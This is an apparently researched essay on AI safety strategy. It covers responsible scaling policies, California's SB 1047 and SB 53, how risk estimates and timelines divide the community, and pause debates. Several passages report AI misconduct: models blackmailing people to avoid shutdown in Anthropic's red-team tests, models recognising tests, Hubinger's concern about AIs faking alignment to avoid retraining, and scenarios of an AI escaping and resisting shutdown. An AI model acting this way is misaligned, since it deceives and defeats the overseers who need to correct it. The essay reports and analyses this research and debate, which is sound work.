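Simeon Campos, who had been writing AI standards with risk experts from other industries, made the most detailed attack on RSPs that October. In *Responsible Scaling Policies are risk management done wrong*, Campos (2023) argued that dangerous industries first decide how much risk is acceptable and then prove they have stayed below it. American regulators require designers of nuclear reactors to show that core damage would occur no more than once in 10,000 years. An RSP identifies an ability that would be alarming, but sets no limit on the likelihood of catastrophe beyond which the company must stop.

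Campos took an example from Anthropic's policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the outside world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate that the chance was as low as one in a thousand. If the model did escape, nobody could tell whether Anthropic had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

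METR's suggested threshold for bioweapons had a similar problem. It was the point where a model could make most people with a life sciences degree as effective as specialists with doctorates. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if only 10% of those graduates could build a weapon, and said no one could answer without a stated level of acceptable risk.

Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew to estimate the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Some put it above 1%, and as high as 5%. These figures came from informal conversations, so they reflect how worried his acquaintances were more than the real risk. The comparison with reactors is also hard to apply, because engineers understand how reactors fail, while a precise number for an AI model might be little more than a guess. Campos anticipated this objection, noting that nuclear engineers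 began to estimate such probabilities in the 1970s, when they too understood the worst accidents poorly. He thought the practice had made the industry more careful.

IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, supports him on the main point. Its first recommendation is that companies define risk thresholds that outsiders can verify.

Defenders of RSPs conceded much of this. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, called Anthropic's tests "extremely rough and preliminary" and wanted independent oversight of changes to the policy, which Anthropic only had to publish and have its own board approve. But he thought it valuable that particular test results would require particular actions, and was well over 90% confident that the ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. A commenter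 on Hubinger's post said that nobody had written a better policy because nobody knew how. A critic accepted this but argued that if companies did not know how to scale safely, they should have told governments so, and said that they would strongly prefer government intervention to their own best guesses.

Christiano estimated that a very good RSP, properly carried out, might reduce the risk tenfold. He acknowledged that the remaining risk could still be too high. People could reasonably object to calling a private company's conduct "responsible" if it created a 1% risk of extinction, and he thought the name might have to change. A commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* called the tenfold estimate "wild" because so much depends on how hard alignment is. Even companies without an RSP may succeed if alignment is easy, while an RSP helps with extremely hard alignment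 only if it stops a company for a very long time.

### The exception for dangerous rivals

METR suggested an exception to keep less careful competitors from taking the lead. A company might in some circumstances continue if it believed its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

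Campos called this the "white knight clause" and said it destroyed the commitment, because every company can see itself as the good one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would say that they had to stay at the frontier to solve alignment, while Meta and the French company Mistral would say that they were preventing a concentration of power. He also thought that a warning would achieve little if the government was so inattentive that the world needed a company to rescue it. He was relieved that Anthropic had included only a weaker version of the clause.

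He suggested a different conditional promise, in which companies would commit to much stricter safeguards if every other large developer accepted them too, enforcement was reliable, and the government gave permission under competition law. This would show which safeguards each company thought were really necessary, without requiring it to fall behind its competitors by acting alone. But the promise would not restrain any company until every large developer had agreed.

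The exception became more important as Anthropic revised its policy. Years later, a commenter on Hubinger's post compared the policy's first two versions. In the first, Anthropic said that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. In the second, it said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival had passed a danger threshold or was about to, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic loosened the pledge again in 2026.

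Another commenter quoted a later podcast in which Karnofsky denied that RSPs had ever been a promise to pause "no matter what everyone else is doing". METR's original text supports him, since it included the exception. But Anthropic's first policy and the title of Hubinger's post gave readers good reason to expect a stronger commitment. In practice the pause depended on both the danger of a company's own models and what its competitors were doing, and supporters had publicised the first condition much more than the second.

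### Whether RSPs would replace laws

Campaigners most feared that companies would offer RSPs to governments as an alternative to regulation. Campos expected companies to lobby for a weak version by arguing that a pause was unrealistic and would harm innovation. He thought officials would accept it because they could not tell a strong RSP from a weak one, and because it appeared to offer safety without slowing progress. He wanted companies to rename RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state at the top of each one that governments should not adopt it as public policy.

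The critics had some evidence, because Dario Amodei had made the kind of remark that Leahy and Alfour complained about. Discussing Anthropic's policy on the Logan Bartlett podcast on 6 October 2023, he described racing ahead and pausing as two extremes. He said he had some sympathy for people who wanted to pause, but their position "doesn't make much sense to me either".

On 26 October, in response to readers' concerns, METR edited its page to say that voluntary commitments would probably be insufficient and that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation "now or in the future". In a footnote, it added that it did not want to suggest that conditional pauses were a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one globally and reliably.

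Christiano and Karnofsky both wrote that regulation was necessary. Christiano thought RSPs would make it easier by giving legislators existing practices to copy and by making serious precautions seem normal. He said he would have "significant reservations" if he believed the opposite. He had mostly seen people discuss RSPs in settings where the likely alternative was to do less. Karnofsky thought it would be unfortunate to resist an improvement just because someone might mistake it for a complete solution.

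A defender of RSPs objected that Campos had spent almost his whole post proving that they were insufficient, which hardly anyone disputed. The defender thought the important question was whether weak rules now would make strong rules easier or harder to pass later, and expected AI's growing economic importance to give legislators many more opportunities to legislate. Campos thought there was too little time for repeated revision. He asked for an example of an industry whose safety rules had become much stricter within five years, and noted that aviation had taken decades and many crashes.

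By early 2025, even a sympathetic reader of Hubinger's post thought the plan looked worse than before. The reader saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt reasonable RSPs if powerful AI was close. Anthropic had still not specified its requirements for the fourth safety level, about a year and a half after its first policy. The reader thought RSPs might be pauses done right if they had the force of international law, but not if they were voluntary. Hubinger replied that government regulation had always been part of his plan. California had already tried to regulate AI by then.

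### SB 1047

In 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Before training a powerful model, a developer would have had to be able to shut it down completely and have a written safety and security protocol. According to Fortune (2024), the bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model or $10 million on adapting one, which would have exempted most start-ups.

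SB 1047 had three sponsors, meaning outside groups that promoted the bill, according to a press release from the California State Senate. They were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth-led campaign group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. The bill therefore tested whether safety advocates could turn something like an RSP into law with allies from outside their community.

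In July 2024 the bill still let the state sue a company for large penalties before any harm had occurred if the company's protocol did not meet certain standards. The company's tests had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would issue guidance that companies would have to consider.

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it would not support the bill in this form. It proposed removing the agency and most enforcement before harm occurred. Companies would have to publish a protocol and be honest about it, but they would decide what went into it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the legal liability. Anthropic argued that this was fair because developers can train an AI to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, whereas no court would blame a laptop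 manufacturer because a terrorist planned one on its machine.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked, so a state agency might require the wrong ones. Its leaders had spent months drafting its RSP and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic added that liability should appeal even to people who doubted the danger, since they could choose, "at their own peril", not to guard against risks they did not believe in.

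Many safety advocates found Anthropic's position hard to accept from a company founded to be careful. Liability deters a company that expects to be sued and to survive the catastrophe. It works least well on companies that do not believe in the risk, and a catastrophe they caused would harm others too. Advocates also wondered how the government could learn to supervise AI if the law left it without an expert agency. Others in the community thought Anthropic's warning about overeager enforcement was reasonable and regarded its letter as a serious contribution, even though they wanted the company to support the bill.

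The legislature accepted many of the amendments. It dropped the proposed agency and greatly narrowed the state's power to enforce the bill before harm occurred, although the attorney general could still ask a court to intervene early and companies would still need outside audits. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. It most valued the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans and test results, because nothing then prevented them from misleading the public about either.

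In the same letter, Anthropic estimated that serious misuse of AI might become possible in as little as one to three years, and that detailed rules might become appropriate in as little as two or three. By those estimates, the danger could arrive a year or more before the rules. Anthropic proposed dealing with this by passing a flexible law quickly. That is consistent with its estimates, but it leaves the companies to decide what is safe during the period when mistakes would matter most.

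OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, saying in a letter to Wiener, also dated 21 August, that it supported federal regulation. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that only a clear federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill. He said he would also support a federal law, but that Congress had been slow to regulate technology. Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Congress, so it and OpenAI disagreed less about who should ideally regulate AI than about what to do when Congress did not act.

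Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047* (2024) that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Musk's xAI supported it. He wrote that Anthropic "dithered" before supporting it.

The bill passed the State Assembly in late August, and Newsom vetoed it the following month. Anthropic had blamed much of the opposition on the bill's supporters, saying they had thought too late about unnecessary burdens. But OpenAI wrote its letter after most of those burdens were gone, and it did not object to any that remained. The concessions did not win over the bill's largest opponents, but they may have secured Anthropic's cautious support. Nobody can say whether the stronger version would have reached the governor's desk.

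### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and industry experts for recommendations, and Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. The bill required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protected whistleblowers. An early analysis for the California State Assembly describes a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support AI research and safety testing. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too, along with the Secure AI Project.

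Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state laws, but said that powerful AI would keep advancing whether or not Washington agreed on rules. Newsom signed the bill later that month.

Legislators had weakened the bill before it passed. According to a later analysis for the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually caused harm. They also permitted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and let companies submit confidential summaries of the risks from models they used internally instead of publishing them. This last change matters to people who fear that the most dangerous models will be those a company uses to automate its own research, because the public may not hear about them.

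The final bill was closer to Anthropic's proposal of July 2024 than to the version of SB 1047 that Anthropic had refused to support:

| | SB 1047 in July 2024 | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Had to meet state standards | Company publishes it and chooses the content | Company publishes it and largely chooses the content |
| Time to report an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
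| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees only | Employees only |
| New state agency for AI | Yes | No | No |
| Liability for a catastrophe | Yes | Yes, depending partly on the quality of the plan | No new liability |

The last row shows where SB 53 fell short even of what Anthropic had wanted. In its 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic warned that if a law required only transparency, companies might announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted liability or some other strong incentive as well. A fine of $1 million is unlikely to deter a company that spends more than $100 million on training a single model.

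Safety groups nevertheless supported SB 53, and they had reasons to. Before it passed, a company could abandon or misdescribe its safety plan without breaking any law written to prevent this. Now California can penalise a company that does so, and officials will receive reports they can learn from. Hubinger's plan, however, was for governments to turn the companies' promises to stop into rules binding on everyone. SB 53 makes companies publish their plans and follow them, but a company can legally keep building more powerful models if it never promises to stop, or if it rewrites its plan before the promise takes effect.

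## How beliefs about danger and timing divide the community

Joe Carlsmith and Joe Rogero both think that no AI company is on course to build superintelligence safely. Carlsmith went to work for Anthropic anyway, but when engineers ask Rogero about joining an AI company, he tells them all to stay away. Someone's view of the danger predicts their strategy only loosely. Their strategy also depends on how much they think careful work could reduce the danger, whether they think AI could do much of that work, how soon they expect superintelligence might arrive, and whether they trust the people who run the companies.

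### How likely a catastrophe is

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees how likely humanity was to go extinct or be permanently disempowered before 2100. They published 59 answers in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026). The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

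The respondents had different outcomes in mind. One put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment might not be bad in itself. Another was thinking mostly of indirect dangers, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. In the discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who guesses that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction within 300 years. Together those figures imply a roughly 9% chance of extinction, so someone who gives 35% for takeover and someone who gives 9% for extinction may hold the same view.

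A single percentage also doesn't show how much of the estimate reflects ignorance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, but could be as high as four in six.

Critics of the summit survey objected mainly to its sample. One guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another proposed judging the summit by whether it had invited the fiercest critics from groups such as MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning, and expected a middling score, but did not know who had been invited. An attendee thought about half of the groups listed were decently represented. The survey is good evidence that prominent people disagree widely, but it cannot show how common each view is in the community.

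People who think the risk is high have more reason to support a halt, because it could remove more risk. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, told McLean for *Big Picture AI Safety* that she put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. She was more worried that AI would permanently concentrate wealth and power, which she thought about 5% likely. But Shlegeris, who puts the risk at 35%, wants to prepare safety methods for people inside the companies to use.

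According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Greenblatt thinks the world could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7% if it had the political will for international coordination and invested heavily in safety. He calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". People who agree have reason to want both a treaty and better safety research, while those who think safety research cannot work have reason to want only the treaty.

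### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky is close to that second position. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). In September 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*).

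Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without writing its goals into it or knowing what most of those numbers do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process gives an AI whatever drives happened to accompany success in training, and that these drives may differ greatly from what its developers wanted. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, though people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

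A superintelligence with strange goals could harm people without hating them, because whatever it wanted, it could get more of it by taking the resources they depend on and preventing them from switching it off. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would win any conflict, probably by means people could not foresee. They also think humanity gets only one attempt. Researchers can practise on weaker AIs, but their methods must then work the first time on an AI strong enough to kill everyone. If all of this is right, it hardly matters whether a careful or a careless company builds superintelligence first, and the only safe policy is for everyone to stop trying to build it.

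Clara Collier, who edits the magazine Asterisk, thinks the book claims too much. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review, she objected to the book's argument that current techniques will necessarily fail, not just that they might. She said this argument relies on those techniques revealing nothing about a future superintelligence. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI acquires overnight both the ability and the desire to escape. If abilities grow gradually, researchers should be able to learn something about the next model from tests on the current one. Other critics cite an older objection by Paul Christiano, who thought selective breeding was a better comparison for AI training than natural selection. Breeders can look at each generation and choose the animals with the temperament they want.

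Each side accuses the other of relying on a long chain of assumptions. One participant in the discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* leaned towards MIRI's view on several questions, including how likely a sudden jump in AI ability is and whether an AI might care slightly about people. However, the participant was no more than 75% sure of any of these views. If the argument needed three such claims and they were independent, 75% confidence in each would give 42% confidence in the conclusion.

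*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reverses this reasoning. It argues that many things must go right for a race to superintelligence to end well, and that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that they all will. It concludes that the remaining chance of ruin, at least 10%, would be enough to justify stopping. The reply also accuses the philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, of staking humanity's future on a single approach. MacAskill answered that the book came closer to doing that, since he wanted to try many approaches at once. He also said he was not an optimist, because he expects people to ruin the future even if alignment goes well.

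### Whether AI can do the alignment research

Researchers who think alignment is hard but tractable also reply that people may not have to align a superintelligence themselves. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team and now works at Anthropic, makes this case in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He agrees that nobody knows how to align an AI much smarter than people, but he thinks people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. People could still read and understand its work, and it could find out how to align its successors. He expects such an AI to come from a series of small improvements to existing models, which would let researchers improve the safeguards as they go.

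OpenAI had already tried this plan. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike discussed the OpenAI team's aim of solving alignment within four years by building a trustworthy automated researcher. OpenAI dissolved the team in less than a year. By January 2026, Leike thought such a researcher was close. Claude was writing almost all of his new team's research code and doing most of the reading of records of what models had done.

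Leike was also encouraged by the models' behaviour. His team uses one AI to tempt another into misbehaving, for example by threatening to shut it down, and a third to judge the result. By this measure, the models Anthropic released in September and November 2025 were much better aligned than those it had released in May. Behaviour such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown fell to almost zero. A model might behave well because it recognises a test, but when Leike's team removed training data that had made one model better at recognising tests, the model also became less misaligned. Anthropic ran these tests on its own products. The tests also involve models whose work people can still check, so they cannot settle the dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, who worry about AIs whose work people cannot check.

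Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger makes much the same distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), which he adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff. He uses a difficulty scale by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Towards the easy end, alignment is like building a steam engine, where people can fix faults as they find them. Harder levels are like the Apollo programme and, beyond that, proving whether P equals NP, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Hubinger thinks most current models are fairly well aligned, but that researchers have little evidence to rule out the Apollo level because they have met only the easy versions of the main problems.

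Hubinger worries most about training AIs to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as the head of a company does. Such training rewards gathering resources and power. An AI that developed long-term goals of its own would have a reason to pretend to be aligned, so that training would not change those goals. At the start of 2024 he put the chance that this would become a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and nearly two years later it still worried him most. By then he had lowered his estimate of the chance that merely learning to predict text would make a model misaligned, from 5–10% to 1–5%.

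He supports automating alignment research but does not want to depend on it. People would first have to align the automated researcher, which might require solving some of the hard problems. They would also need to understand those problems well enough to judge its work, and a race might not leave it enough time. One of Leike's readers argued that many copies of one model would be less able to correct one another than human scientists are, because they would tend to make the same mistakes. Those mistakes would be hard to isolate, because a model makes small judgements at every stage of its research. Some participants in the 2026 summit asked whether the plan amounted to anything more than "build a superintelligence and hope for the best".

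If Leike is right, safety researchers can probably do the most good at a frontier company, which will have the best automated researchers first. If his critics are right, only more time can help, and a halt is the most direct way to get it. Hubinger wants far more research before anyone builds superintelligence, yet he works at Anthropic and prefers conditional commitments. He is confident that companies can manage the steam-engine version of the problem. One critic disagreed, replying that governments and developers would fail at even an easy problem unless they took extinction more seriously.

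### How soon superintelligence may come

Respondents to the 2026 summit survey also estimated when AI would be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median date was 2030 for a 25% chance and 2033 for a 50% chance. Because the question included manual jobs, some respondents gave later dates than they would have for office work alone. The estimates are for when AI could do these jobs, not when employers would replace people, and superintelligence could come later.

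People who expected AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, but the correlation was only 0.25, so timing accounts for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. Timing had a clearer effect on priorities. Respondents who expected this level of AI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a misaligned AI from taking over, while the others leaned substantially towards spending less. Overall, 73% wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent dictatorship. When asked which fields most needed significantly more resources, respondents chose advocacy and policy most often, and only 15% chose technical safety research. This does not mean they supported a halt, because "advocacy" can cover many demands and they may have chosen whatever they thought others neglected.

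Short timelines can support opposite strategies. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* describes its writer's decision to leave alignment research after about three and a half years and work on stopping the race, in the belief that too little time was left to solve the problem. Shlegeris, with a similar sense of urgency, looks for cheap safeguards that a company in a hurry might accept. Campaigners think a halt would provide time that would otherwise be lacking. Their opponents think governments could not arrange one soon enough, so people should work with the companies that will be at the frontier at the critical time.

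People in the community also disagree about how quickly AI would advance once it could do AI research. Of the 17 people McLean interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, four thought a very rapid acceleration likely and one thought it unlikely. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years. David Krueger, an academic AI researcher, found it highly plausible that the world could go from fairly normal life to superhuman AI out of control in less than a month. A conditional pause could work on Cotra's timescale, because companies would have time to test models and react. They might not have that time on Krueger's timescale, which favours stopping well before the danger point.

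### How far to trust company leaders

Some people think a frontier company should first build an AI alarming enough to persuade world leaders of the danger, and then use its lead over its rivals to work on safety. The discussion of *Plan 1 and Plan 2* includes this plan among the arguments against an immediate pause. The plan depends on the company's leaders giving up their lead when it is most valuable. People who trust them to do this have good reason to help the company stay ahead, while people who don't should want binding rules before then.

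The essay describes people who want status and have persuaded themselves that they must build superintelligence first because they will do it most safely. One participant in the discussion thought that wanting to feel important and in control was a stronger bias than wanting money. This participant also accused Dario Amodei of helping to start the race that Anthropic uses to justify its actions, and thought it wrong for people to work for him without acknowledging this. But the participant had also talked to people who understood the whole argument for doom and sincerely disagreed with parts of it. Someone else replied that an expert with influence over AI policy cannot respectably hold such a view without defending it in public against serious criticism.

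People who distrust AI companies do not always refuse to work with them. Karnofsky's case for working at Anthropic requires only that its leaders be better than those who would replace them at the frontier. Conor Barnes decided to keep listing OpenAI's security jobs even though he had lost confidence in the company. Many people who cooperate with the companies evidently do not think trust is enough, since the summit's participants widely agreed that companies' voluntary commitments need independent oversight.

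### Two illustrations

Two examples with invented figures can show how such beliefs reverse a decision. They are illustrations, not estimates.

Suppose a careful company adds 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe by speeding up the race. If its safety work and its influence on other companies remove 5 points, the company lowers the risk by 3 points overall, but if they remove only 0.5 points, it raises the risk by 1.5. Someone unsure which figure is right should want the company to exist if they think the higher one is more than one-third likely, because the expected reduction is then larger than the 2 points the company adds. Leike and Rogero could agree about everything the company does and still disagree about whether it should exist, because one thinks the higher figure is more than one-third likely and the other thinks it is less.

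Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a halt by 2 percentage points but causes a backlash that adds 0.5 points of risk. If a halt would cut the risk from 30% to 10%, the extra chance of one lowers the risk by 2% of 20 points, or 0.4 points, so the campaign raises the risk by 0.1 points overall. If a halt would cut the risk from 90% to 30%, the extra chance lowers the risk by 1.2 points, so the campaign lowers it by 0.7 points overall.

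On these assumptions, the campaign is worthwhile only if a halt would remove more than 25 percentage points of risk. The median respondent to the summit survey put the total risk at 25%, so at least half of respondents should oppose the campaign even if a halt would eliminate the risk. If the campaign instead raised the chance of a halt by 4 points, the halt would need to remove only 12.5 points of risk, and many respondents could support it. Disputes about campaigning can therefore depend on small differences in how effective people expect it to be, which nobody can measure well.

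The two decisions are also partly separate. Someone can support both if they believe that the company removes 5 points of risk and that the campaign does net good. This reasoning fails if companies react to the campaign by refusing to cooperate with safety researchers, because the campaign would then reduce the good the company does.

### Camps or plans

In October 2025, Max Tegmark divided the community into two camps, which leave little room for such a person. He said Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", while Camp B does not want to race at all. As he describes Camp A, its members think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. Camp B thinks racing will lead to extinction, tyranny or an AI nobody can control. Tegmark said Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments,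 while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which would still allow powerful AI tools. He said most people, including top decision-makers, were unaware of the two camps and thought people could only be for or against AI.

Tegmark's account of the two camps' policies fits some people badly. Karnofsky, Christiano and Hubinger all think regulation is necessary, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, although that law is far weaker than the rules for licensing a drug. One person complained that Tegmark did not seem to understand their position, which was to seek strong global coordination, invest in safety in case that failed, and not expect a relatively responsible developer to stop alone. Others objected that his title, "Which side of the AI safety community are you in?", encouraged people to identify with a faction instead of examining particular beliefs. A defender answered that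 the two groups really were trying to do different things, and that if one of those things would kill everyone, people had to say so even if doing so caused some polarisation.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* groups people by what they work on. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build an aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go as well as possible even if the race continues. People who expect a race to end in catastrophe tend to work on Plan 1, and those who think a little safety work may be enough, or at least easier to achieve than a treaty, tend to work on Plan 2. But people can work on one plan without opposing the other. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* warns that asking people to choose a side could push sincere Plan 2 researchers closer to those who just want to win the race.

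The essay also claims, without giving figures, that Plan 2 receives far more money, so extra effort might do more good in Plan 1 even for someone who thinks Plan 2 is more likely to succeed. One commenter agreed with the general principle that people should consider how neglected a plan is as well as how likely it is to work. Another thought the two plans did conflict, because someone who has given up on stopping the race has a reason to want their own side to move faster.

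The limited evidence on the community's preferences fits a spectrum better than two camps. In McLean's interviews, three people wanted to slow AI down in some way, three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, and one supported a pause. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, would have preferred slower progress but opposed the pause proposals because he thought they were a panicked response to baseless theories. In an EA Forum poll with 39 votes, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause immediately, and 21% wanted a pause if AI reached a particular threshold. Another 31% preferred other regulation, and 5% wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American company. Neither sample was representative. Most of the interviews did not cover a pause, and a critic pointed out that the poll included no large donors and nobody from Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours.

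### How little argument changes people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment in April and May 2023 that tested whether prolonged discussion could bring people's views on AI risk closer together. Researchers recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not. The skeptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting competitions, and two experts on AI or its risks. The worried participants were all such experts, whom Open Philanthropy's staff and other effective altruists had suggested. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for events before 2030 that might change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

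At the start, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.10%. By the end, the estimates were 20% and 0.12%, though many participants said something other than the discussion had changed theirs. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming does not explain it either, because both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100.

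The two groups differed more about what would happen afterwards. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group pointed to the example of large mammals, many of which died out after a more intelligent species arrived. The groups were much closer when asked about severe harm of any kind over the next thousand years, which the worried group gave a 40% probability and the skeptics 30%.

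One of the best tests the participants found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover by 2030 that an AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer should close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Most of the skeptics were professional forecasters from outside AI safety, so the experiment cannot show how far a Plan 1 campaigner and an Anthropic researcher would move in the same exercise. Those two probably disagree less to begin with, but they would also have jobs and friendships at stake.

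In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) found a similar clustering of beliefs among 111 AI experts, mostly academics. One group thought of future AI as a tool that people could always switch off, while the other expected it to behave like an agent and develop a drive to preserve itself. The least worried experts also knew the least about ideas in AI safety, and Field concluded that explaining those ideas better might help. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn them, so the correlation does not show that explanation would change anyone's mind. Only 10% of the people he contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most from one fellowship programme, so the survey is weak evidence about divisions within the community.

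For both groups of forecasters, one of the most informative signs was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. In a community where people share offices, friends and employers, such peer influence could keep a whole group's views the same for years, or shift them quickly once a few respected members change their minds.

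## Whether a pause could be agreed, enforced and ended

Many people who would welcome a worldwide halt to frontier AI development still refuse to campaign for one, because they doubt that governments could agree on it, enforce it or end it sensibly. The AI safety community first debated these doubts at length in September 2023 on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Ben West, who organised the debate, wrote in *Debate series* (2023) that the Future of Life Institute's letter seemed unlikely to produce a pause, but had drawn attention to slowing AI as a way to reduce existential risk.

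The posts in the EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate* (2023) disagreed widely. David Manheim wanted a pause on large training runs under a multilateral agreement, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI broadly agreed with him in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023). Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire by depriving safety researchers of better models, causing a sudden jump in AI ability once it ended, and pushing development underground or into countries with looser rules. Matthew Barnett feared that a pause might never end. An anonymous researcher at a large AI company preferred conditional pauses. Aaron Scher thought it was not obviously better to get dangerous AI later, though he went on to co-write MIRI's draft treaty.

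Scott Alexander summed up the debate that October in *Pause For Thought*. The participants had not agreed on what a pause was, whether one was possible, or whether it would help, but they more or less agreed on what a successful one would need. Governments would ban models trained with more computing power than some limit, such as the amount used for GPT-4, and leave smaller models alone or put them under a regulator like the one for medicines. They would also monitor advanced chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not join the pause.

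### If rivals carried on

The most common objection to a pause is that China, or a less careful company, would keep going. This is a serious problem for a unilateral pause. If the closest rival is two years behind, the leader can stop for just under two years without losing first place, but it will then have almost no lead left to use if a more dangerous moment comes later.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that leading companies need their lead, and some market power, to take precautions such as closer monitoring or a delay when something looks risky. He says that if they stopped now, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. He was supporting Alexander, who had recently attacked a position he called "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). As Decker describes it, SURA means that AI companies should stop whether or not others do,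 worried employees should resign at once, and everyone should rely entirely on politics. *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) links to two quick replies from critics, one of which accuses opponents of unilateral pauses of attacking a straw man.

Decker also believes there is no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which makes waiting seem low-risk. Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent. His argument about leads doesn't apply to the kind of treaty PauseAI and MIRI want, which would bind trailing companies as well as leading ones.

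The difficulty with a coordinated pause is getting China to join and stay in. The 2023 participants hoped to pressure outsiders by denying them chips. That looks less promising now, because DeepSeek trained a model with about four times the computing that MIRI's draft would allow, despite American limits on chip exports to China. China might still join for its own safety. As Katja Grace argued earlier, a country has little reason to cheat if it believes that winning would kill it too.

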